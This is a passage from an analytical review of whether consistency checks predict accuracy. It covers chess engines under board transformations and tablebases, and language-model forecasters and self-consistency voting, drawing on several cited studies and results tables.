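Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cut violations by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on the threshold. Apart from the single-node case, the points lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so each doubling of the search divides the violation rate by a roughly constant factor. That factor is about 1.4 for differences above 0.05 and 1.9 for those above 0.25. If the trend for the 0.05 threshold continued, a hundredfold reduction would take about 6,000 times as much search.

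This check is also the one most likely to improve with more search. It compares an evaluation with a second one made a move later, when the engine can use its whole search budget on the line it chose, so the difference between them roughly measures how much the first search missed. The other three checks could behave differently, and the paper reports no such series for Leela on those.

### Equal strength, unequal consistency

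The same paper warns that consistency varies between engines of different design in ways that need not follow standard measures of performance. The evidence is in its tests of Stockfish, another open-source engine. Stockfish 15.1 could evaluate positions either with a small neural network or with a "classical" formula that human experts had written. Fluri and colleagues adjusted the search until each version scored about 50% against Leela in at least 1,000 games. The neural version needed 81,000 nodes, and the classical version, whose evaluations are cruder, needed about 4.1 million (another passage says 1.4 million). They also ran the classical version with only 81,000 nodes, where it would lose most games to the neural one. The table gives the share of positions with differences above 0.25:

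| Check | Neural, 81,000 nodes | Classical, 4.1 million nodes (equal strength) | Classical, 81,000 nodes (much weaker) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended moves | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Position mirroring | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Forced moves | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Board transformations | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |

The engines in the first two columns are equally strong, but the neural version fails three of the checks about three times as often. Between the engines in the first and third columns, the much weaker one does slightly better on two checks and much worse on the other two. The mirroring scores alone are not enough to tell which of these two engines is stronger.

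The last two columns fit the Leela result, since the same engine commits fewer violations on every check when it searches far more. Both findings can hold because an engine can be strong through good evaluations or through a lot of search. Fluri and colleagues read their results as slight evidence that search improves consistency more than a well-trained evaluation does. If so, two equally strong engines will differ in consistency when one relies more on search and the other on evaluation, but more search will make either engine stronger and more consistent.

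In an extreme case, a program that only counted material, with nine points for a queen, five for a rook and so on, would play terribly but pass both checks perfectly, because rotating the board or swapping the colours doesn't change the count. A strong engine can also contradict itself without choosing worse moves. If it evaluates a won position at 0.9 and its mirror image at 0.6, it may well play the winning move in both.

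The size of a violation also depends on the scale of an engine's evaluations. Doubling all of them would double every violation without changing the engine's moves. This is one reason not to compare Leela's percentages with Stockfish's. Leela outputs a certain win only when it has found a forced checkmate, whereas Stockfish does so whenever its advantage is large enough, which inflates the differences between Stockfish's evaluations.

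### Do the violations vanish with deeper search?

Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) applied similar checks to Stockfish in *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* and reported many violations. They had Stockfish search ten plies (single moves) ahead. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reproduced these results in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), then varied the conditions. They interviewed four titled players, who all considered ten plies too shallow for any use.

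Deeper search did not consistently reduce violations. On the original positions, which included random boards and checkmate puzzles, increasing the depth from 10 plies to 15 or 20 raised the share of violations after a colour swap by about 7 percentage points, averaged over different tolerances, and lowered the share after a reflection by about 2 points. On positions from real games, deeper search lowered the colour-swap share by nearly 8 points. In a larger set of 21,000 positions from the chess site Lichess, searched to 20 plies, an average of 3.4% failed the reflection check, and the evaluations almost never differed by more than about a third of a pawn.

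A violation can also disappear and come back. In one position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, the engine gave the original and colour-swapped boards similar evaluations at every depth from 12 to 19 plies. At 20 plies, it put one side's advantage at 0.66 pawns on the original board and 2.17 on the colour-swapped one. The evaluations agreed again at 21 plies, and at every depth from 25 to 30. An evaluator who tested only at 20 plies would have recorded a serious failure.

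Martin and colleagues then let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each. In every position, they found a depth beyond which the violations stopped. This is good evidence that most violations are temporary, but it can't rule out rare exceptions. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, finding no lasting violations in 200 positions only puts their rate below about 1.5%. At 3,200 nodes, Leela's recommended-move violations above 0.25 occurred in 0.03% of positions, and a sample of 200 would probably include no violations that rare.

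They also traced the differences to the order in which Stockfish examines moves. Stockfish skips lines that can't improve on what it has already found. Transforming the board changes the order in which it lists the legal moves, so it skips different lines and can reach a different evaluation. When they modified the program to list moves in matching order, 95% of the differences on random positions at 10 plies disappeared, as did about 65% of those on Lichess positions. At 20 plies, the change eliminated only 5% to 10% of the differences, though it brought about half below 0.4 pawns. Between 10 and 20 plies, the typical difference shrank but the average rose slightly, mainly because Stockfish sometimes found a forced checkmate on one board and missed it on the other.

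Martin and colleagues call this behaviour a feature rather than a bug and conclude that such checks don't yet find real faults in Stockfish. That is reasonable for a programmer looking for something to repair, but one of the two evaluations is still off by at least half the difference between them. The error comes from stopping a calculation early, so these violations mostly reflect how unfinished the search is. That would explain why they become rarer with more search. It also means engineers could remove many of them without making the engine better. According to Martin and colleagues, a permanent fix to the move order would slow Stockfish down without meaningfully improving its play.

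### Marking engines against exact solutions

Endgame tablebases give the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, kings included. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to mark Leela's moves in nine types of endgame with three or four pieces. A move counts as a mistake if it turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They compared an early network, rated 1717 in games among Leela's own versions, with a later one rated 3062. Haque (2021), in a thesis with the same title, gives the mistakes at four search budgets. Over all nine endgames, with about 20.7 million positions, they add up to:

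| Nodes | Weak network | Strong network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 2,062,448 (10%) | 47,586 (0.2%) |
| 400 | 171,949 | 714 |
| 800 | 115,659 | 249 |
| 1,600 | 79,991 | 89 |

Stronger engines are also more accurate here, since a better network and more search both reduce mistakes. Going from 400 to 1,600 nodes cut the strong network's mistakes by a factor of eight, but the weak network's by only about two. Over the same range, Leela's recommended-move violations fell by a factor of 1.9 to 3.3. The comparison is rough, because the mistakes were measured on older networks' moves in simple endgames, and the violations on a newer network's evaluations in middlegames. Still, it gives no reason to assume that halving the violation rate halves the error rate.

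The tablebases also show how wrong a single evaluation can be. In one position, White has a pawn about to promote against a rook. Two king moves win and a third only draws. The strong network gave the position after the drawing move 0.91, although its true value is 0, and gave the positions after the winning moves 0.85 and 0.39. The engine still chose the drawing move after searching 1,600 nodes and needed about 12,000 to find a win. If the network also gave 0.91 to the left-right reflection of the drawn position, it would pass the reflection check despite an error of nearly half the scale.

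Accuracy on a single position can also come and go as the engine searches more, much as agreement did in the Carlsen position. In another endgame, the network alone ranked the winning pawn move first, but with searches of 400 to 1,600 nodes the engine chose a king move that only drew. It returned to the pawn move at about 2,700 nodes.

Equal ratings don't guarantee equal accuracy either. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) chose a rating of 2850 for both engines but compared their networks without search, so the engines were only loosely matched in strength. When each side had a king and a rook, Stockfish's network gave up the win in 1.6% of winning positions and Leela's in 0.2%. With a queen and rook against a lone pawn, Leela's network did worse, giving up the win in 1.1% of positions compared with 0.3% for Stockfish's. A 400-node search on four of the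 harder sets of positions sharply reduced both engines' mistakes and narrowed the gap.

A study that checks consistency and marks accuracy on the same positions would settle the matter. The tablebase studies came close but removed symmetrical duplicates from their data to save work. Haque and colleagues list a consistency check on symmetrical endgames as future work. The pawnless boards that Fluri and colleagues tested had eight pieces, one more than the seven-piece tablebases cover.

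### Looking for the worst positions

All the percentages so far depend on which positions the researchers tested. To see how much, Fluri and colleagues ran the guided search mentioned earlier, which found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling. The search used a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on evolution, which starts with 1,000 random pawnless boards and favours those whose evaluation changes most when the board is rotated 180 degrees. It then swaps pieces between pairs of these, makes small random changes and repeats the process for up to 20 generations. They restarted it with new boards until it had examined 50,000 positions, as many as in a random sample, with Leela searching 1,600 nodes.

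In the random sample, 0.05% of positions had differences above 0.5, compared with 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3% in three runs of the targeted search. One of those runs also found a difference above 1, half the scale, which random sampling never did. But only about 9% of the targeted search's positions differed by more than 0.05, compared with 15% of the random ones, so an evaluator who counted every violation above 0.05 would have concluded that the targeted search had found safer positions.

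A low violation rate therefore describes an engine on one kind of input. An opponent or a malicious user has good reason to search for failures, and a low rate doesn't limit what they can find. The algorithm's percentages come from boards chosen for causing failures, so they don't measure how often such boards occur. Strange pawnless positions, for example, may never arise in a real game.

### Language models as chess evaluators

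Language models are much weaker at chess than engines, so an engine can serve as an approximate answer key. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models from late 2025, five of them with reasoning switched off, to evaluate positions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). They measured accuracy as the distance from Stockfish's evaluation at ten plies, and consistency as the average result of four tests, including colour swaps, left-right reflections and switching from chess notation to a description in words.

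The consistency and accuracy rankings matched except that the first two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, traded places, giving a Spearman correlation of 0.94. But the fourth test compares how much a model's evaluation changes after a move with how much Stockfish's changes, so it partly measures accuracy. Without that test, the last two models also narrowly trade places, and the correlation is 0.89. That is still high, but it rests on six models whose average errors ranged from 3.3 to 7.4 pawns, a spread wide enough for even a crude measure to separate the best from the worst.

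Every model did badly on a fifth test, which rotated pawnless boards by 180 degrees. No model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for more than 10.6% of the 500 pairs. The models often rejected the rotated board as illegal, and 818 of these answers falsely claimed that one side had more than one king. In other pairs, a model reported a forced checkmate for at least one board. The average counted only pairs in which both boards got ordinary evaluations, so it left out most of these failures. GPT-5.1, however, gave ordinary evaluations to both boards in 366 pairs, and in 352 of those the evaluations were more than three pawns apart. Including rotation in the average moved GPT-5.1 from first place to fifth, largely because it had given ordinary evaluations where other models had not.

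## Do more consistent language models forecast better?

Among the language models that researchers have compared so far, those that contradict themselves less tend to have better Brier scores. But the link is strong for some consistency checks and missing for others, and a check that tracks accuracy on one set of questions may not do so on another.

Forecasting allows a more direct test than chess because every question eventually gets an answer. Paleka and colleagues ran the first such test in 2024. They needed questions whose answers they knew but the models couldn't have seen in training. One set came from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. It contained 242 questions that closed between May and mid-August 2024, after the training data of all their models ended, and that passed a quality check by GPT-4o.

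For the second set, a language model wrote questions from news articles about events in July and August 2024. The answers were usually yes because the articles reported things that had happened, so the model also wrote variants with some details changed. For example, it turned a question about India's wheat and rapeseed harvest into others about wheat and sugarcane in Pakistan and wheat and hazelnuts in Turkey. A model with web access then looked up the answers, with an error rate below 5% in the researchers' tests. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,000 of these questions.

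GPT-4o turned both sets into groups of related questions for the ten checks described earlier. Pairing questions at random can produce absurd combinations, such as SpaceX's value given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so a language model scored 2,000 combinations for relevance and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check. Most forecasters then answered 5,000 groups, one question at a time. OpenAI's o1-preview answered only 50 groups per check because it was too expensive to run on the full set.

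The paper lists 15 forecasters built from eight models, including two versions of GPT-4o. Seven gave only a probability and eight reasoned first. None could search the web. Paleka and his co-authors left out any forecaster with a Brier score above 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, because very bad forecasters would have inflated the correlation. The plots in the published version show 14 forecasters for the market questions and 12 for the news questions. The missing ones are all Llama models that answered without reasoning.

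### Which checks tracked accuracy

The table gives the correlation between each consistency score and the Brier score. A positive number means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The noise-based columns use the paper's second measure, which allows for random error. The second column shows again which checks a forecaster would pass by always answering 50%.

| Check | Always 50% | Arbitrage profit, market | Arbitrage profit, news | Noise-based, market | Noise-based, news |
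| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | Pass | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | Pass | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | Pass | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| AndOr | Pass | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| And | Pass | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Or | Pass | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| But | Fail | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Cond | Fail | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
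| CondCond | Fail | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| ExpEvidence | Pass | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| All ten combined | Fails three | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Cond and CondCond, which multiply conditional probabilities, correlated well with accuracy in every column. Negation, the simplest check, had a correlation of 0.60 on market questions and −0.36 on news questions. The combined scores correlate positively with accuracy on both sets of questions. Five of the 40 correlations for single checks are negative, all on news questions, although the paper's introduction states that its consistency measures correlate positively with accuracy on both sets.

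With so few forecasters, many of these correlations could be due to chance. By the usual 5% standard, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in either direction to differ significantly from zero with 14 data points, and about 0.58 with 12. The −0.36 is therefore weak evidence that forecasters with more consistent negations are less accurate, though it does show that the promising result on market questions didn't repeat. The combined arbitrage score on news questions, at 0.49, also falls short of the standard, while the noise-based score meets it. Even these thresholds are too low, because many of the forecasters are the same model with and without reasoning, so they aren't independent data points.

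The exclusion rule may also explain some of the difference between the two sets of questions, because it removed two more forecasters from the news comparison than from the market one. If those Llama models were both inaccurate and inconsistent, leaving them out would have weakened the news correlation. Excluding them would still be reasonable, since an evaluator choosing between decent forecasters cares about the correlation among them.

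The correlation between consistency scores and accuracy also depended on how violations were measured. On market questions, the correlation for the ExpEvidence check was 0.20 using arbitrage profit and 0.77 using the noise-based measure. For the But check, the figures were 0.20 and 0.67. This is probably because a few very large violations can dominate a forecaster's average arbitrage profit, whereas the noise-based measure grows only in proportion to the size of the violation.

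Some checks may have been more informative than others because a constant 50% forecast fails them (second column of the table), though the paper doesn't test this explanation. On news questions, the three checks that such a forecast fails had an average arbitrage correlation of 0.70, while the other seven averaged 0.03. On market questions, the averages were 0.63 and 0.41. A model that moves its forecasts towards 50% whenever it is unsure will have a mediocre Brier score but will pass most of the checks easily, and only those three would detect this.

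The ExpEvidence check fits this reading. Like Cond, it uses conditional probabilities, but a forecaster who always answers 50% passes it, and its arbitrage correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. The And check is an exception, because it was among the better checks in every column even though the same forecaster passes it.

### Consistency against an exam score

Better models tend to be better at everything, and Paleka and his co-authors acknowledge that this accounts for part of the correlation. For comparison, they report how the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, correlated with their Brier scores: 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. The combined arbitrage scores correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49, but a dozen or so forecasters are far too few to establish a difference that small.

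To see what these numbers mean in practice, suppose an evaluator has two forecasters and picks the more consistent one. If consistency and accuracy together follow a bell curve, a correlation r makes this the more accurate forecaster with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π:

| Basis for choosing | Market questions | News questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exam errors | 69% | 62% |
| All ten checks, arbitrage profit | 71% | 66% |
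| All ten checks, noise-based | 82% | 73% |
| Cond alone, arbitrage profit | 87% | 75% |

A coin flip would be right 50% of the time. The exam requires no forecasting questions, so an evaluator gains little from the extra work of scoring all ten checks by arbitrage profit.

Cond looks much better, but nobody chose it in advance, and the highest of ten noisy correlations is usually partly luck. The correlation also held up on the news questions, but most of the forecasters were the same, so this is weaker confirmation than a test on new models would give.

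The Brier scores were an imperfect standard. A strong model whose training data ends early can score worse than a weaker model trained on more recent news. This probably lowered the correlations for both the checks and the exam.

### Newer models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and several open-weight models, on a single kind of question. Each prompt gave the last 60 daily returns of a stock, scaled by their standard deviation, with the dates but not the company's name. The researchers split the next day's return into four ranges, with edges at −1, 0 and 1, and asked for the probability of every combination of ranges except none and all four. They asked about each of these 2⁴ − 2 = 14 events in a fresh session. They did this for two stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025, for a total of 100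 stock-days.

Across the 15 models, the Spearman correlation between arbitrage profit, calculated here by linear program, and Brier score was 0.9143. A model's ranks on the two measures differed by less than two on average. A rough 95% range for the correlation is 0.76 to 0.97, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in which models were tested.

Arbitrage profit varied far more across models than Brier score did. Profit ranged about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit but only 32 in Brier score. This is partly because a single return settles all 14 events for a stock-day, so the accuracy scores depend on just 100 outcomes, some of them from the same day's market. Consistency doesn't depend on outcomes, so the same number of questions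 measures it far more precisely.

The Brier scores are also close together because hardly anyone can predict tomorrow's return. If scaled returns followed a normal curve, the four ranges would have probabilities of about 16%, 34%, 34% and 16%. A forecaster who used these probabilities would expect a Brier score of about 0.205, the average of p(1 − p) over the 14 events. Some of the 15 models scored above that and others below. The more accurate models may therefore only have stayed closer to sensible base rates, without any special information about the stocks.

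Some of the correlation also follows from arithmetic. Mistral's average profit of 0.199 means that, on a typical stock-day, any coherent forecast would differ from Mistral's by about 20 points on at least one of the 14 probabilities. By the coherence theorem, moving to the nearest coherent forecasts would improve Mistral's mean Brier score by at least 0.199²/14, or about 0.003, whatever the stocks did. That minimum is about 15% of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst of the 15 models, and the true gain is probably larger. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same minimum is below 0.000001.

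This makes the study a good test of whether incoherent models make avoidable errors, but not of whether coherent models know more. The correlation could be weaker on questions about elections or wars, where knowledge matters more.

### Had the models seen the outcomes?

Several models' training data extends past December 2025, so it may include the returns they were supposed to predict. Andrews and Sarkar warn that this may have affected the accuracy scores. A model that had memorized a return could answer each of the 14 questions with 0% or 100% and be right every time, making its answers both perfectly coherent and perfectly accurate. Memorization would therefore strengthen the correlation between coherence and accuracy even if coherence had no relation to forecasting ability.

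The scores suggest that the models rarely recalled the outcomes, if at all. A model that recalled them would have a Brier score near zero, and the best score was 0.1966. GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, was released ten days before the first date in the sample, so its training data can't have included the returns. Still, the scores are so close that a slight advantage from recall would be enough to change the models' ranking.

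### A mention of coffee

The wording of the prompt is a more serious problem. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to the questions for GPT-OSS-120B, and most of these made its answers clearly less coherent, some by about a factor of ten. Even a note that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning had a clear effect. Coherence fell most when the note expressed optimism or when the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but guessed 70%.

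Adding useful information to the prompt could also reduce coherence. Coherence improved when the prompt listed how often past returns had fallen in each range, but got much worse when the model was told to count those frequencies itself and adjust them by judgment. It also got much worse when the prompt included the company's name and a recent headline.

Asking about all 14 events in one prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced it, but pairing more loosely related events increased it. A developer could therefore get an almost perfect consistency score for GPT-OSS-120B just by asking all the questions in one prompt.

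Andrews and Sarkar didn't test whether the ranking of the 15 models would survive a change of prompt. The most and least coherent models' scores differed by a factor of a hundred, so a tenfold change in one model's score could move it past many others, unless their scores changed by the same factor. Two consistency scores are therefore comparable only if the models answered the same questions in the same format. Even on the same check, results can vary with the questions. In the study by Paleka and colleagues, o1-mini failed 41% of the Cond checks on market questions and 66% of those on news questions.

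### Predictable changes of mind

Forecasts can also be inconsistent over time. Someone who expects to put an event at 80% tomorrow has no good reason to put it at 70% today. New evidence may move a sound forecast up or down, but nobody should be able to predict from the forecast alone which way it will move on average. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, apply the idea to language models that reason before they answer. They take the model's belief before a step of reasoning, b, and the change in belief that follows, Δb, and fit a straight line across many questions:

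Δb = β₀ + β₁b + ε

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁. Suppose reasoning moves a forecast of 20% to 17%, leaves one of 50% unchanged, and moves one of 80% to 83%. The change rises by 6 points, from −3 to +3, as the initial forecast rises by 60 points, so the score is 0.1. A positive score means reasoning tends to push the model further in the direction it already leaned, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. For a reasoner who updates correctly, the expected score is zero.

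This check is looser than the others in this section. A violation appears only as a pattern across many questions, because good evidence may well justify going from 80% to 83% on any single question.

He and his co-authors tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, with no special instructions, with instructions to think critically, or with instructions to argue only for what they already believed. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The scores averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, and 0.103 on debatable opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. These scores are per step, so the effect can add up over a long chain of reasoning. In debates on forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and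 none of the 18 was clearly different from zero.

To compare the Martingale Score with accuracy, researchers treated each combination of model, instructions and reasoning method as one data point, based on more than 100 questions, and used the score's absolute value. On forecasting questions, combinations with larger Martingale Scores had worse (higher) Brier scores. For step-by-step reasoning, the Brier score was just under 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and above 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of question, reasoning method, model and instructions.

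These forecasters were barely better than a constant 50%, and some were worse. Paleka and his co-authors excluded forecasters that bad to avoid inflating their result, so the two correlations cover different ranges of skill. Some of the combinations were also bad on purpose, because the instructions to argue for an existing belief told the model never to hint at the opposite view. That could easily raise the Martingale Score and harm the forecast at the same time. The statistical adjustment corrects for some of this, but the evidence is mostly correlational and doesn't justify the Martingale Score paper's claim to have shown that entrenchment causes inaccuracy.

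A positive score can also come from underconfident first guesses. If a model says 60% for events that happen 80% of the time, good reasoning should move its forecasts away from 50%. That makes the forecasts more accurate but also produces a positive slope. The score can't distinguish underconfident first guesses from biased reasoning, since both are departures from correct updating.

The score also may not measure the tested models' own beliefs. GPT-4o assigned the probabilities by reading each chain of reasoning. It was instructed to give its own estimate, as an independent observer, before the first step and after each one. The starting belief therefore seems to be GPT-4o's, whichever model did the reasoning. Two people each rated about 20 problems, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. These correlations show that GPT-4o reads the reasoning much as people do, but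 not that its ratings match the probabilities the tested models would have stated.

According to its limitations section, the study did not demonstrate a correlation between consistency and accuracy for paper reviews, although one of its captions describes a positive correlation in all the setups. The researchers suspect that the problem is the answer key, which relies on noisy acceptance decisions. In a 2021 experiment at a large AI conference, decisions by two independent committees correlated at only 0.58.

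*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a later post from a research fellowship at Anthropic, repeats the broader claim that this kind of bias predicts worse performance at both forecasting and academic review. But it also compares different system prompts, averaged over about ten models, and finds no correlation between forecasting accuracy and review accuracy. A score that tracks forecasting accuracy therefore may not track review accuracy, so the link is established only for forecasting.

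### What the studies compared

All three studies report that consistency goes with accuracy, but they mean different things by both.

| | Paleka and colleagues | Andrews and Sarkar | He and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 242 from forecasting sites, 1,000 from news | Next-day returns for 100 stock-days | Forecasting sites, with paper reviews as a second test |
| Inconsistency | Breaking a rule that links two to four questions | Any incoherence among 14 events | Changes of belief that the starting belief predicts |
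| Each data point | A model, with or without reasoning | A model | A model with one set of instructions and one reasoning method |
| Link with Brier score | 0.62 and 0.49 for all checks combined | 0.91, by rank | Positive for forecasting, not shown for reviews |

A correlation is usually higher when the things compared differ more and the measurements are less noisy, so the 0.91 doesn't mean that the linear program is a better measure than the ten checks. Andrews and Sarkar gave their models identical data and asked about events whose logic was exact by construction, and their least coherent model was about a hundred times worse than their best. Paleka and his co-authors used questions on many subjects, some with imperfect answers, and had dropped the worst forecasters.

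Each study compares whole models or setups, and none reports whether the forecasts on which a model contradicts itself are less accurate than its other forecasts. Paleka and his co-authors released every forecast and violation along with the outcomes, so anyone could check whether GPT-4o's Brier score is worse on questions where it failed the Cond check.

The studies also provide little evidence about forecasters that search the web, as the better systems now do. Paleka and his co-authors wanted to include one but couldn't get it to run because the news service it relied on had changed.

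### The questions that resolve in 2028

All the outcomes in these studies came within months, and Paleka and his co-authors only hypothesize that the correlation will hold for longer horizons. Their 2028 benchmark could eventually test this. Its 900 questions are written as if on 1 October 2024, and most have a deadline of 1 January 2028. Examples include whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row and whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union.

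The benchmark has 300 groups of questions for each of the ten checks. So far the paper reports results for one forecaster, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. When failures were measured by arbitrage profit, this forecaster failed 66% of the groups for Cond, 65% for CondCond and 58% for But, compared with 49% for Negation and 7% for Consequence. Cond, CondCond and But were its three worst checks, and they are also the three that a forecaster would fail by always answering 50%.

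Testing the hypothesis requires many models' answers to all these questions, recorded before the outcomes are known, because a correlation can't be computed from a single forecaster. Some outcomes are already known, and a model trained in 2026 may have learned them from its training data, which would give it an accuracy advantage over GPT-4o unrelated to forecasting skill. Evaluators could avoid this by counting only questions that were still open when the newest model's training data ended.

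Scoring the benchmark early would be misleading. A question about whether something will happen before 2028 can resolve yes at any time, but it usually can't resolve no until the deadline. The questions resolved so far will therefore include too many yeses, and a forecaster that gives high probabilities to everything would look better than it is.

Unlike ordinary tests, the benchmark has no answer key to leak, so a model that saw the questions in training doesn't automatically get a better score. A developer could still train a model to pass the checks, so Paleka and his co-authors suggest that a future version keep some questions secret.

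Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B to forecast a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. Its average profit was 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, three to four times the 0.0021 for the next day. That doesn't show that the model gets worse at longer ranges, because the figures hardly differ between two years and ten, and the long-range prompt was longer and more complicated, which could itself make the answers less coherent. The two-year forecasts can be checked in the second half of 2027, a little before the 2028 benchmark, but they too come from only one model.

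## Is an answer that a model keeps repeating likely to be right?

An answer that a language model repeats across samples is more likely to be right than one it gives only some of the time. On hard questions, though, even an answer with 80% agreement can be wrong about half the time. Most of the evidence compares answers from the same model, so it helps show which of a model's answers to trust, a question the forecasting studies didn't test.

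Self-consistency began as a way to get more accurate answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning, drew 40 samples per question and kept the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. They argued that different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. They also found that accuracy on GSM8K was higher when more of the samples agreed, and suggested using agreement to estimate a model's uncertainty. Developers have since used agreement to decide which answers to accept, when to stop sampling and which questions to send to a stronger model.

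Voting helps on a question only if the model's most common answer is right. Otherwise it can do worse than a single sample, which may still happen to be right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for a Qwen model and 65.7% for a Llama model. Overall accuracy still rose by a few points for both models because voting raised accuracy a lot on a few questions. When the most common answer is wrong this often, a confidence score is useful only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

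### Ding's audit

Ding's data came from 53 students on a graduate computer science course, who drew 265,000 samples, 50 at a time. The 394 questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, an American maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Each student ran one of three comparisons: nano against mini, mini with and without step-by-step reasoning, or mini against GPT-4.1. On average, 2.5 students sampled each question under each condition.

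The table gives the mean self-consistency, the share of majority answers that were right, and Spearman's correlation between the two across questions:

| Model | GPQA: self-consistency | GPQA: majority right | GPQA: correlation | AIME: self-consistency | AIME: majority right | AIME: correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 0.39 | 23% | 0.47 |
| Mini (against nano) | 0.83 | 51% | 0.30 | 0.51 | 32% | 0.59 |
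| Mini, direct answer | 0.80 | 52% | 0.26 | 0.58 | 36% | 0.55 |
| Mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 0.61 | 44% | 0.58 |
| Mini (against GPT-4.1) | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 0.46 | 24% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.46 | 17% | 0.31 |

All twelve correlations are positive, and none is plausibly due to chance. But they range from 0.20 to 0.59, whereas a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would reach about 0.87 if half the answers were right.

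AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, is easier to interpret. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen question the majority got right has higher self-consistency than a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with ties counting as half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data that Ding released and found values from 0.61 to 0.85.

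### The largest model agreed with itself most

GPT-4.1 had the highest self-consistency on GPQA, but its majority answers were right slightly less often than mini's on the same questions. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Ding's figures also imply how often the majority was right when agreement was lower, which the last column gives approximately:

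| Model on GPQA | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Right when agreement is at least 80% | Right when agreement is lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nano | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Mini (against GPT-4.1) | 62% | 64% | 32% |
| Mini, step by step | 59% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 35% |

Low agreement was a good reason to doubt any model's answer, since guessing among four options would get 25% right. High agreement was much weaker evidence of a correct answer for GPT-4.1 than for mini. About seven in ten of GPT-4.1's wrong majority answers had at least 80% agreement, so accepting every answer at that level would have meant accepting most of its errors.

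Drawing more samples would not have exposed many of these errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who ran GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement among samples, with at most 30% of them correct. Zhang, Tang and colleagues used the other runs of each question to estimate which wrong answers a model favoured, then simulated independent samples with those preferences. On GPQA, the simulations reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in runs with a wrong majority. Most of that agreement therefore reflects a stable preference for one wrong option, which more samples would repeat. On AIME, the simulations reproduced 59% to 78%, and the remaining agreement may come from differences between the students' prompts.

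Ding suggests that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, concentrates a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more accurate, but the audit didn't test this. Ding also simulated a system that starts with a small model and passes questions with low agreement to a larger one. At best, the system's majority answers were right on 36% of the questions, compared with 40% for always using mini. The system did worse because it sent its hardest questions to a model that was no better at them.

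Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples on average, and the majority answer was wrong just as often. For this purpose, agreement only has to predict the answers in the remaining samples, not whether those answers are correct.

### Four options or a thousand numbers

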